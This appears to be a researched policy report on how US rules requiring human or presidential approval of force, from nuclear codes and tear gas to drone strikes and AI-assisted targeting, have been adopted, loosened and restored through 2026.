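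The 1977 change began as a way to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews. Each would have to return to duty more often, so the command decided to let one member sleep during a shift. That weakened the rule that two people must watch each other, so the command removed the code from the launch centres and arranged to send it with the launch order.

The navy resisted adding a code until the 1990s, arguing that launching from a submarine already required so many people that a code was redundant. In 1992 a commission on nuclear safety recommended one anyway. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney accepted the recommendation, and President Clinton later made it a presidential directive. Since 1 October 1997 each captain's launch key has been in a safe that the crew can open only with a combination worked out from the launch message, according to an article published by the Naval Submarine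 League. The commission wanted a wider margin of safety now that the Cold War was over, though it did not believe that a crew would launch without authorization. The second code also gave captains more confidence that an order was real.

### Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

American commanders in the Korean War occasionally asked to use tear gas in combat, and Washington never agreed. In Vietnam the American command began asking for it in March 1964, hoping to subdue fighters who hid among villagers. A public uproar led General William Westmoreland, the American commander, to restrict the gas, according to *The 'Real' Tailwind*. In September 1965 a Marine battalion commander used it without Westmoreland's permission to drive people out of hiding, and the press covered it favourably.

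The breach helped to loosen the rule. Westmoreland asked for confirmation of his authority, and Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Johnson that the Secretaries of State and Defense agreed, provided that Westmoreland did not use gases that cause vomiting. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, allowed one operation. George Ball of the State Department wanted the operation done quickly because he expected the Red Cross conference that October to condemn tear gas as a chemical weapon. When the operation caused no outcry, the Pentagon gave Westmoreland general advance permission for the war on 3 November, about six weeks after McNamara had allowed the single operation.

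American troops in Vietnam routinely used tear gas in combat, including to force enemy soldiers out of tunnels and bunkers, much as Ukraine says Russian troops have done since 2022. The US government kept saying that the gas saved civilians, but by the spring of 1968 officers in the field were telling headquarters that they seldom used it for that purpose. Between 1962 and 1971 American aircraft also sprayed more than 70 million litres of herbicide on forests and crops.

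Nixon renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons in November 1969. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* shows that he excluded tear gas and herbicides and promised a separate directive on who could authorise them. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memo* (1969), which seems to be a draft from the same month, would have required the president's approval to use tear gas in each theatre of war and each type of situation, except for riots and base security. The promised directive was probably "Authorization for Use of Riot Control Agents and Chemical Herbicides in War", dated 11 August 1970, which Moorer (1973) lists in *Memorandum JCSM–487–73 From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*.

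The Senate turned this directive into a public rule by delaying the Geneva Protocol, the gas ban of 1925. Nixon had sent the Protocol back to the Senate in 1970 with the view that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides. The Foreign Relations Committee held hearings and asked him to reconsider. After Gerald Ford became president in 1974, Kissinger told him in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted the option of using tear gas and herbicides first. Ford chose a compromise in which the government would keep its reading of the treaty but give up most first use as a matter of national policy.

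Fred Iklé presented the compromise to the committee in his *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. He mentioned that a directive still in force already required the president's advance approval for any use in war. The Senate consented on 16 December 1974, and Ford ratified the Protocol on 22 January 1975, nearly fifty years after Congressman Burton proposed the ban in Geneva.

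Ford (1975), in *Executive Order 11850*, then made the approval rule public on 8 April. American forces may not use tear gas or herbicides in war without the president's approval in advance. The order also renounces first use, with exceptions. Herbicides may clear plants inside bases and around their immediate defences. Tear gas may save lives in defensive situations, such as:

- controlling rioting prisoners of war
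- stopping an attack by fighters who use civilians as a screen
- rescuing downed aircrews in remote places
- protecting convoys from disturbances or paramilitary groups behind the front

In 1967, a company of American soldiers that found enemy soldiers in a bunker with no civilians nearby could have thrown in tear gas under Westmoreland's general permission. Since 1975, the company's captain has needed the president's approval, and clearing a bunker of soldiers does not resemble any of the listed exceptions.

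Later presidents have used the order without repealing it. George W. Bush authorised American forces to use tear gas in Iraq in 2003, after the Pentagon pressed for it. Officials in his administration later told senators that they read the order more loosely than its critics did. But no president has restored the general permission of 1965, and the order was still printed in the official US Code in April 2026.

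The Senate helped again in 1997, when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on the condition that the president not alter or eliminate Ford's order. The senators who wanted this condition were mainly trying to protect the order's military exceptions from a stricter reading of the Convention, but the condition also made the requirement for presidential approval harder to drop.

### Interrogation after 2001

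Approval rules also cover force against prisoners. Before September 2001, the US Army's interrogation manual prohibited violence and threats, and no commander could authorise them. The United States had joined the UN Convention against Torture, and a 1994 federal law made torture abroad a crime. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which covers wars that are not between states, also forbids cruel treatment.

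President Bush decided on 7 February 2002 that Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions did not protect members of al-Qaeda. On 1 August the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch, advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. A second opinion the same day approved ten interrogation methods for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. The officials who asked for these opinions said they feared another attack. The government weakened the 1994 law against torture by reinterpreting it in secret, without repealing it.

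The military's own authorisation came on 2 December 2002, when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved methods for the prison at Guantánamo Bay that included stress positions, forced nudity and the use of dogs to frighten prisoners. He added a handwritten note asking why prisoners had to stand for only four hours when he stood for eight to ten hours a day. Alberto Mora, the navy's chief civilian lawyer, threatened to put his objections in writing, and Rumsfeld withdrew his blanket approval six weeks after giving it. By then the methods were spreading, and a Senate committee later traced their spread to Afghanistan and to Abu Ghraib in Iraq, where soldiers photographed themselves abusing prisoners.

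Those photographs became public in April 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew its opinion on organ failure that June. But in May 2005 the department secretly approved the CIA's methods again. That autumn the Senate voted 90 to 9 for an amendment by Senator John McCain, who had been tortured as a prisoner in North Vietnam. The amendment became part of the Detainee Treatment Act, which Bush signed on 30 December. The Act limited military interrogators to the methods in the army manual and banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment by any American official.

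The Act did not confine the CIA to the manual. When Bush signed it, he declared that he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief, which suggested he might set it aside in an emergency. In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that Common Article 3 did protect al-Qaeda prisoners. Bush responded in 2007 with an order that let the CIA continue with a shorter list of methods, and in 2008 he vetoed a bill that would have bound the agency to the manual.

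On 22 January 2009, his second full day in office, President Barack Obama revoked the 2007 order and applied the army manual to every agency. He also told the CIA to close its secret prisons. Any successor could have reversed these decisions with a signature. In December 2014 a Senate committee published the summary of its study of the programme. The study counted at least 119 prisoners and found that the CIA had misled the government about the results. The CIA disputed some of the findings. McCain and Senator Dianne Feinstein then put Obama's rule into the annual defence act, which the president signed in November 2015. The law limits every agency to the manual during armed conflict. It requires the Pentagon to publish changes to the manual thirty days before they take effect, and forbids any that would permit the use or threat of force.

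Donald Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding. In January 2017 newspapers published a draft order that would have started a review of whether to reopen the CIA's prisons, but he never signed it. His Defense Secretary, James Mattis, opposed torture, and the new law would have made any revival harder, though which mattered more is difficult to say.

None of the officials who approved the interrogation methods stood trial. A special prosecutor closed his inquiry into CIA interrogations in 2012 without charging anyone. Courts did convict eleven soldiers over abuses at Abu Ghraib, and one CIA contractor for beating an Afghan prisoner who died.

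### Strikes outside declared war zones

On 22 May 2013, Obama signed the Presidential Policy Guidance, which set rules for killing terrorism suspects outside "areas of active hostilities", mainly in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Armed drones had made such attacks frequent, and civilian deaths had brought protests abroad and criticism at home. Under the rules, the target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be impossible in practice. Those planning a strike also needed "near certainty" that the target was there and that no civilian would be hurt.

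A proposal to kill a named person went from the military or the CIA to lawyers and senior officials from several departments. If they disagreed, or if the target was American, the president decided. Commanders complained that the process was slow. The guidance did not apply in Afghanistan, Iraq or Syria, and the president could waive any of it. The government kept the text secret until a lawsuit led to its release in 2016.

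Trump began loosening the rules in March 2017 by declaring parts of Yemen and Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which took them outside the guidance. He replaced the guidance that October. Under the new rules, the White House approved a plan for each country, and commanders chose targets within it without sending each one to Washington. They no longer had to show that a target posed an imminent threat to Americans. The general standard was still near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, but some country plans required only "reasonable certainty" for adult men. The military reported 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019, up from about 14 in 2016. The new approval rule probably contributed to this rise, although Trump also wanted a more aggressive campaign.

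President Joe Biden suspended these rules on the day he took office in January 2021, and commanders again needed White House permission. The United States carried out no strikes in Somalia for the next six months. In July 2021 the regional command ordered one without White House permission, reasoning that it needed none to defend Somali partner troops under attack. Biden signed permanent rules in October 2022. They again required near certainty that a strike would not harm any civilian, and generally required the president to approve each person added to the list of targets. The exception for defending partner forces remained, and most later strikes in Somalia relied on it.

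The second Trump administration loosened the rules again within weeks of taking office. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly gave commanders wider authority to choose targets and launch strikes and raids without asking Washington. American forces carried out more than 100 strikes in Somalia that year, about ten times as many as in 2024. From September they also attacked boats that the administration said were carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, and killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. The administration told Congress that it was at war with the cartels. In the first boat attack, an admiral ordered a second strike that killed two survivors clinging to the wreck. Members of Congress opened inquiries, whereas nobody had censured the American captain after the shooting of the *Buyo Maru* survivors in 1943.

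### The civilian-harm programme

An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the crew wrongly thought an aid worker's car carried a bomb. The Pentagon at first called the strike "righteous". The *New York Times* then identified the victims, and later that year it published hundreds of the military's own reports on civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, many of them based on hasty inquiries.

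Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm in January 2022 and published it in August. It aimed to give commanders better information before they approved strikes, without changing who could approve them. Specialists would join the staffs that planned attacks, map where civilians lived and challenge assumptions that a building was empty. A new centre would study past mistakes and teach the lessons. Congress wrote the centre into law in 2022, and Austin made the policy a standing departmental instruction in December 2023.

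In early 2025, Hegseth's Pentagon moved to close both the centre and the office in charge of the policy. Most of the specialists had reportedly left or changed jobs by the end of that year. Hegseth had said he wanted fewer restrictions on soldiers, and he dismissed the senior lawyers of the army and air force. Only Congress could formally abolish the centre, because it existed by law, but officials could still take away its staff and its work.

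### Which repairs lasted

| Repair | Instrument | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Coded locks on weapons for NATO, 1962 | Hardware, on a president's order | Complete after about 14 years; no known removal |
| Narrower nuclear authorisation, 1968 | Secret presidential instruction | Unknown after January 1969 |
| Presidential approval for tear gas and herbicides, 1975 | Executive order, backed by the Senate in 1997 | In force after 51 years |
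| Outside codes for Minuteman, 1977, and submarines, 1997 | Hardware | No known removal |
| Army manual for military interrogators, 2005 | Statute | In force after 20 years |
| Army manual for every agency, 2009 | Executive order | Statute since 2015 |
| Strike rules, 2013 | Presidential guidance | Replaced after four years |
| Strike rules, 2021–22 | Presidential guidance | Loosened after four years |
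| Civilian-harm programme, 2022 | Departmental policy, partly statute | Mostly dismantled within three years |

Congress's bans and the locks that engineers built into weapons have outlasted most of the rules that depended on a president's signature alone. Undoing a ban requires persuading Congress, and removing the locks requires technicians to alter thousands of weapons. Both take time and let opponents find out. Obama's strike rules had no such protection, so the next president could loosen them and the one after him could restore them.

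Ford's order is the clearest exception among the rules made by signature. It has survived nine later presidencies, counting Trump's two terms separately, partly because the armed forces give up little under it. Tear gas is seldom decisive, and the president can still approve its use. Ford had also promised the order to the Senate in exchange for ratification, which made it awkward to withdraw. Obama got nothing from Congress in return for his strike rules, and commanders wanted the freedom that those rules took away.

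Some statutes also failed. The torture law of 1994 was in force throughout the interrogations of 2002, but a few lawyers secretly reinterpreted it. The laws of 2005 and 2015 leave less room for this because they refer to a published manual that lists the permitted methods. The law on the civilian-harm centre required the Pentagon to keep an office open, but officials who did not believe in the work could comply by doing very little. In 2019 Trump cancelled Obama's requirement to publish the number of civilians killed outside war zones, but a 2017 law partly made up for this by requiring the Pentagon to report civilian deaths each year. That law did not cover CIA strikes, so the CIA's numbers stayed secret.

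Physical locks also depend more on their owners than they seem to. For years everyone knew the code to the Minuteman crews' unlocking panel, and a president could release the NATO codes to the field with one message. But unlike a written order, a lock prevents a soldier without the code from firing the weapon even if he thinks the order is wrong. Felt, who could pass Eisenhower's authority to his subordinates, could not have passed on a code he did not have.

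These comparisons probably make the statutes look more effective than they are. Congress legislated on interrogation after the CIA had given up its harshest methods. The agency says it last used waterboarding in 2003, and by 2015 few officials wanted it back. The United States also hasn't suffered another attack like that of September 2001 since the laws of 2005 and 2015 took effect, so nobody knows whether they would restrain a frightened government better than the 1994 law did.

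Congress has also been more willing to forbid a method than to say who must approve force. The interrogation statutes ban certain treatment no matter who orders it. The nuclear instructions, the strike rules and Ford's order on tear gas all began as presidential decisions, and the Senate later gave some protection only to Ford's order. Since 2016 members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to stop a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war, but none has passed.

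## Human approval of force in the age of AI targeting, 2012 to November 2026

Presidents and defence secretaries have mostly decided who must approve American force, and have also written the rules for weapons that can choose targets themselves. In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed Directive 3000.09, which is still the Pentagon's main rule on such weapons. The directive has never required a person to approve every attack, though people sometimes think it does.

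### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive mainly governs how the armed services design, test and buy weapons. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not define "appropriate" or mention a human in the loop. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so very little judgment over each shot may count as appropriate. A strike on an apartment block would presumably call for more judgment.

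Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group. Under the glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but the group cannot be all the tanks of a particular model.

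Suppose an officer has to stop an armoured brigade in a valley. She marks a column of six tanks on her screen and fires six missiles, which divide the tanks among themselves in flight. The missiles are semi-autonomous because she chose the column. She then sends twenty drones to search the valley and attack any tank of the enemy's main model. The drones are autonomous because, once she launches them, they may make up to twenty attacks that nobody approves individually. The directive requires the drones to break off or get instructions if they cannot keep to the time and area she intended, and operators must be able to switch them off, but it does not require anybody to watch each attack.

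The under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve those drones before the services could develop them. The same officials, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research, would have to approve them again before any unit received them. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon works against an enemy who is trying to fool it, that lawyers have examined it, and that its operators understand its limits. They approve a type of weapon for a type of use and do not review individual attacks.

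Many weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against missiles and other equipment. Autonomous systems that use only non-lethal means against equipment, such as jamming, are also exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review, but not the separate legal one, in cases of "urgent military need", which are most likely in wartime.

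It is hard to tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems.

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. According to Breaking Defense (2023), it added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review but no major new limits. The Pentagon's own news service agreed that the core was unchanged (Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced, described weapons that need no further intervention "by a human operator". The new text drops "human", but this matters little because its glossary defines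 an operator as a person.

### Software that only recommends

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons. A program that reads intelligence reports and proposes buildings to bomb does not fire anything. If an officer accepts its proposal and a pilot drops an ordinary guided bomb on the building, a person has selected the target, and the senior review does not seem to apply to the bomb or the program.

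The Pentagon has looser guidelines for AI in general, including a 2021 memorandum on the oversight, verification and monitoring of AI tools. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on how ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects were following them. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the projects told the auditors that their requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the tool once troops were using it. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The auditor in charge noted that the guidelines came in a memorandum and were not a binding instruction, so officials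 who ignored them broke no rule.

### Israel's orders of October 2023

The clearest known wartime case of loosened approvals alongside AI-assisted targeting comes from Israel. The main account is a December 2024 New York Times investigation based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The army has not published the orders, and many of the officers spoke anonymously, but the army did not deny the central finding.

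At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas-led attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, Israel's military leadership gave mid-ranking officers new authority to strike in Gaza. They could attack ordinary fighters, who had seldom been a priority in earlier wars, and could risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In previous conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk killing up to five civilians, and only rarely ten or more.

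This was advance authorisation, which Eisenhower had also given in 1957, for an emergency that never came. Israeli officers began using theirs at once. On 8 October the leadership limited the number of civilians that all strikes together could endanger to 500 a day, and two days later it removed the limit. On a few occasions senior commanders approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they expected to endanger more than 100 civilians.

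The Times compared two strikes on the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in a militia allied with Hamas. In 2014 the army took several precautions before hitting the house, and nobody died. When it attacked him again in October 2023, it killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby.

The leadership began tightening the rules in November, under pressure from abroad and needing to conserve munitions. For strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat, it halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger without special permission. The limits were still far looser than before the war. The tightening came too late for most of the people the first order had put at risk. Gaza's health authorities had already counted roughly 15,000 dead by the truce that began on 24 November.

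In its reply to the Times, the army acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said that its forces had consistently followed the law. It called the war unprecedented, citing the scale of the attack, militants hiding among civilians, and Hamas's tunnels. The army was thus defending the new limits as lawful under the rule of proportionality.

### What the software did

The Israeli army used several programs to find targets, including the Gospel, which proposed buildings, and Lavender, which rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. His sources, six intelligence officers, said that early in the war they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to check that it belonged to a man, although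 they knew the program was wrong about one time in ten. The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

According to the Times, the army used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days and turned to these programs for more. It also often used software to estimate how many people were in a building from phone use across the wider neighbourhood, without watching the building itself. Officers applied the order's limit to these estimates, so an underestimate could leave people unprotected. An officer with a limit of 20 who receives an estimate of 12 may approve the strike even if 40 people are sheltering inside.

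The order set how many civilian deaths an officer could accept and how senior that officer had to be, while the software probably increased the number of attacks and made mistakes harder to catch. Without the software, analysts working by hand would have found fewer targets, but officers could still have accepted 20 civilian deaths for each. Under the old limits, the army would still have had the software's long lists of junior fighters, but it could not have bombed most of them at home with their families.

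The software also did not prompt the leadership to loosen the rules on approving force. The leadership issued its order on the first afternoon of the war, before the army had run short of targets. The shock of the attack explains the order better than pressure to keep up with the software.

Both the army and its critics' sources say that a person approved the strikes throughout. A rule requiring a human in the loop would therefore have permitted nearly everything the Times described. Such a rule does not specify how senior the person must be, how long he must look at the evidence or how many deaths he may accept.

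### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

Early in 2026 a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation and, a few weeks later, approved a new edition of its doctrine on how American forces choose targets. It did not tell the public about the new edition. Bloomberg News obtained the unclassified but unpublished document, and its June report, carried by NDTV, is the main source for the document's contents.

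A new chapter on the future of targeting says that current practice keeps a human in the loop. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

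The change would matter most for strikes that nobody has time to check. Suppose a system proposes 60 strikes in an hour, and the officer in charge needs five minutes to examine each. He can examine only 12. With a human in the loop, the other 48 wait, but under human monitoring they go ahead unless he stops them.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the new chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. The official did not say which decisions count as critical, and a statement to a reporter does not bind commanders. Doctrine has more weight because commanders are expected to follow it unless circumstances justify a departure, but a chapter about the future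 gives them no new authority today.

It is unclear how far the Iran war shaped the text. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision had taken several years and that its main changes were the AI chapter and new material on reducing civilian harm. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could prevent certain errors, for example by automatically comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Such a check would help an attacker meet the duty to verify targets without requiring that a machine start the attack.

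### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Section 3 required the Defense Secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Trump did not tell the Secretary whether to keep the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment.

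The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that this could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The deadline was 3 September, but by the end of November the Pentagon had apparently not published a revised directive, so the 2023 text remained the only public rule. The department might have finished a new version and withheld it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Even if the first update is minor, an annual review makes the directive easier to loosen. The original text lasted more than ten years before it was rewritten.

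The same memorandum rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued in October 2024 with a framework that listed forbidden uses of AI. One of them was removing a human from the loop in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The repeal also covered "associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's text does not withdraw that agreement, so the repeal does not necessarily allow AI to launch a missile. Trump also ordered a new policy on governing AI and a classified annex, either of which might contain a replacement.

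Trump also barred suppliers from imposing their own restraints. Anthropic, an American company whose AI the Pentagon used in its Iran operations, had insisted that people make the final decision to use force and that its technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company and the Pentagon fell out over this. The memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or prevent its use, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Kennedy's locks on nuclear weapons worked because someone outside the unit held the code. The memorandum allows officials to build similar locks for AI, but manufacturers may not control them.

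### Congress and the defence bill

Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, with a section on autonomous weapons taken largely from a proposal by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Republican majority accepted it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions:

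- The Pentagon would have to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive requires only that a weapon's design allow them to.
- Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and take manual control.
- Systems would keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses.
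- The senior review in Directive 3000.09 would become law.
- Nobody could use AI or autonomous systems to make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

This would partly define "human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear meaning since 2012. An officer could still launch twenty drones into a valley with one decision, provided someone could supervise them and call them off. The nuclear provision comes closest to a statutory approval rule, but it would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, a use Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It assigned much of the checking to the department's testing office, whose budget the administration wanted to cut by two thirds.

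None of this was law by the end of November. The House and Senate were still negotiating a final bill, as Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported, and a dispute over the size of the defence budget was delaying it. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. If the final text omits the provisions, they may have a better chance next year, because Democrats won both houses on 3 November and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee.

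### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to build and supply drones and other autonomous systems for all the services. Part of the case for it was the war in Ukraine, where drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An internal memorandum of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and for a first operating capability by 1 October. Trump could create the command on his own authority, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate committee's bill provides for a similar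 command with narrower powers.

The plan does not change who may approve a strike, but it may affect future rules, because it would create a command for autonomous weapons with a four-star officer, a budget and dedicated careers. That command would have reasons to resist limits on autonomous warfare, as the army's Chemical Warfare Service did when the Senate considered the gas ban in 1926.

Hegseth has also shortened some approvals, but these concern buying and issuing equipment. On 28 September he told officials to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and to notify him of any request left unanswered for 30 days. The Pentagon said the order did not change the rules on using those weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

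### Which rules have gone

The United States never published a general rule that a person must approve each strike, so it had no such public rule to repeal. The rules of engagement for particular wars may have contained one, but these orders on when troops may fire are mostly secret, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has changed. The 2024 memorandum on AI is no longer in force, and apparently neither is its public ban on taking people out of nuclear decisions. Hegseth reportedly loosened the rules for approving strikes outside war zones in February 2025, but still left the approval to people.

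Directive 3000.09 remains in force while it is being revised. The April doctrine has replaced the 2024 edition, but its passage on AI starting actions describes something the Pentagon may do later. Israel loosened its limits on the first day of the war and partly tightened them within two months, but it never removed the person who approves the strike.

### Geneva, 16 to 21 November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The convention's review conference the next month was the obvious place to start them.

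Nearly 100 countries at the Geneva talks favoured negotiating a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a person giving the final order to fire, according to a Swiss report quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The United States and Russia objected. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold supports a treaty and is openly disappointed.

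Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday a new draft offered a "framework protocol", which few people in the room seemed to understand. The treaty's supporters then conceded one point after another. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the mention of prohibitions.

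The final text gives a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, though the Secretary-General had wanted one finished by the end of 2026. Anews reported that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States kept a veto over every later step, which follows from the consensus rule regardless of his sympathies.

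Even the treaty that the Red Cross wants would cover only part of the problem. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects nobody can predict, and restrict the rest. It would probably not cover a program that proposes names to an officer, who then approves a strike by an ordinary aircraft. Directive 3000.09 does not seem to cover such a program either. The treaty would probably also not cover an order like the one Israel's commanders gave on 7 October 2023 about how many civilians an officer could put at risk.

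## Whether approval rules dropped in an AI-era war could be re-established

A government that requires a person to approve each strike might suspend that rule during a war so that its targeting systems can start attacks themselves. No government has publicly admitted doing this across a whole war, so predictions about what would follow rely on comparisons with other cases. Those who doubt the rule would return point to the history of emergency powers, the speed of automated fighting, and the control a leader gains over forces that need few soldiers.

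### Whether wartime powers last

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew like a ratchet in the twentieth century. In his account, the government takes over decisions it used to leave to others during a war or depression, then gives up some of this authority but keeps more than it would have had without the crisis. Washington took over the railroads during the First World War and later returned them to their owners, as CNN (1987) noted in a review of the book. But the 1920 law that completed the return also gave federal regulators more power over rates and finance.

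A crisis leaves behind agencies and court precedents, but Higgs thought the change in people mattered more. In History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he quotes a passage about the lawyers and academics who served in government during the Second World War and went back to their offices and classrooms with new contacts and a "taste for power". Something similar could happen after a war in which AI started most attacks. Captains who had fought that way would be colonels ten years later, and many might see human approval as a delay, having once fought without it. But in Higgs's framework, as the Mercatus Center at George Mason University explains, a crisis alone does not make new powers permanent, and much depends on what people already believe about government.

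The American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) object in *Accommodating Emergencies* that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism that would let executive power rise in an emergency and then stop it from falling. They think technology and population change explain the long growth of presidential power better than repeated emergencies do. They add that individual rights may have been growing too.

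Wartime restrictions in the United States mostly became milder over time, whereas they should have become harsher if each war had started from the restrictions left by the last. The American Interest's *War Stories* (2006), an opinion article, contrasts the years after September 2001 with the Civil War, when Lincoln authorised military trials for antiwar agitators and sent troops to shut down a newspaper, and with the censorship of the First World War. The article understates how harsh the later period was. It says the government released everyone it rounded up after the attacks within a few weeks, but the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2003 that the FBI took 80 days on average just to clear the immigrants in custody.

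Governments also stop using powers without giving them up. In the 1970s a Senate committee found 470 legal provisions that gave the president extra powers in an emergency, and four obsolete declarations of emergency still in force, according to Bunk, a history website. The oldest dated from the bank failures of 1933. Roosevelt's order for removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast went unused for thirty years without being formally cancelled. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) records that President Ford issued a proclamation in 1976 to make clear that the order had lapsed with the end of the Second World War.

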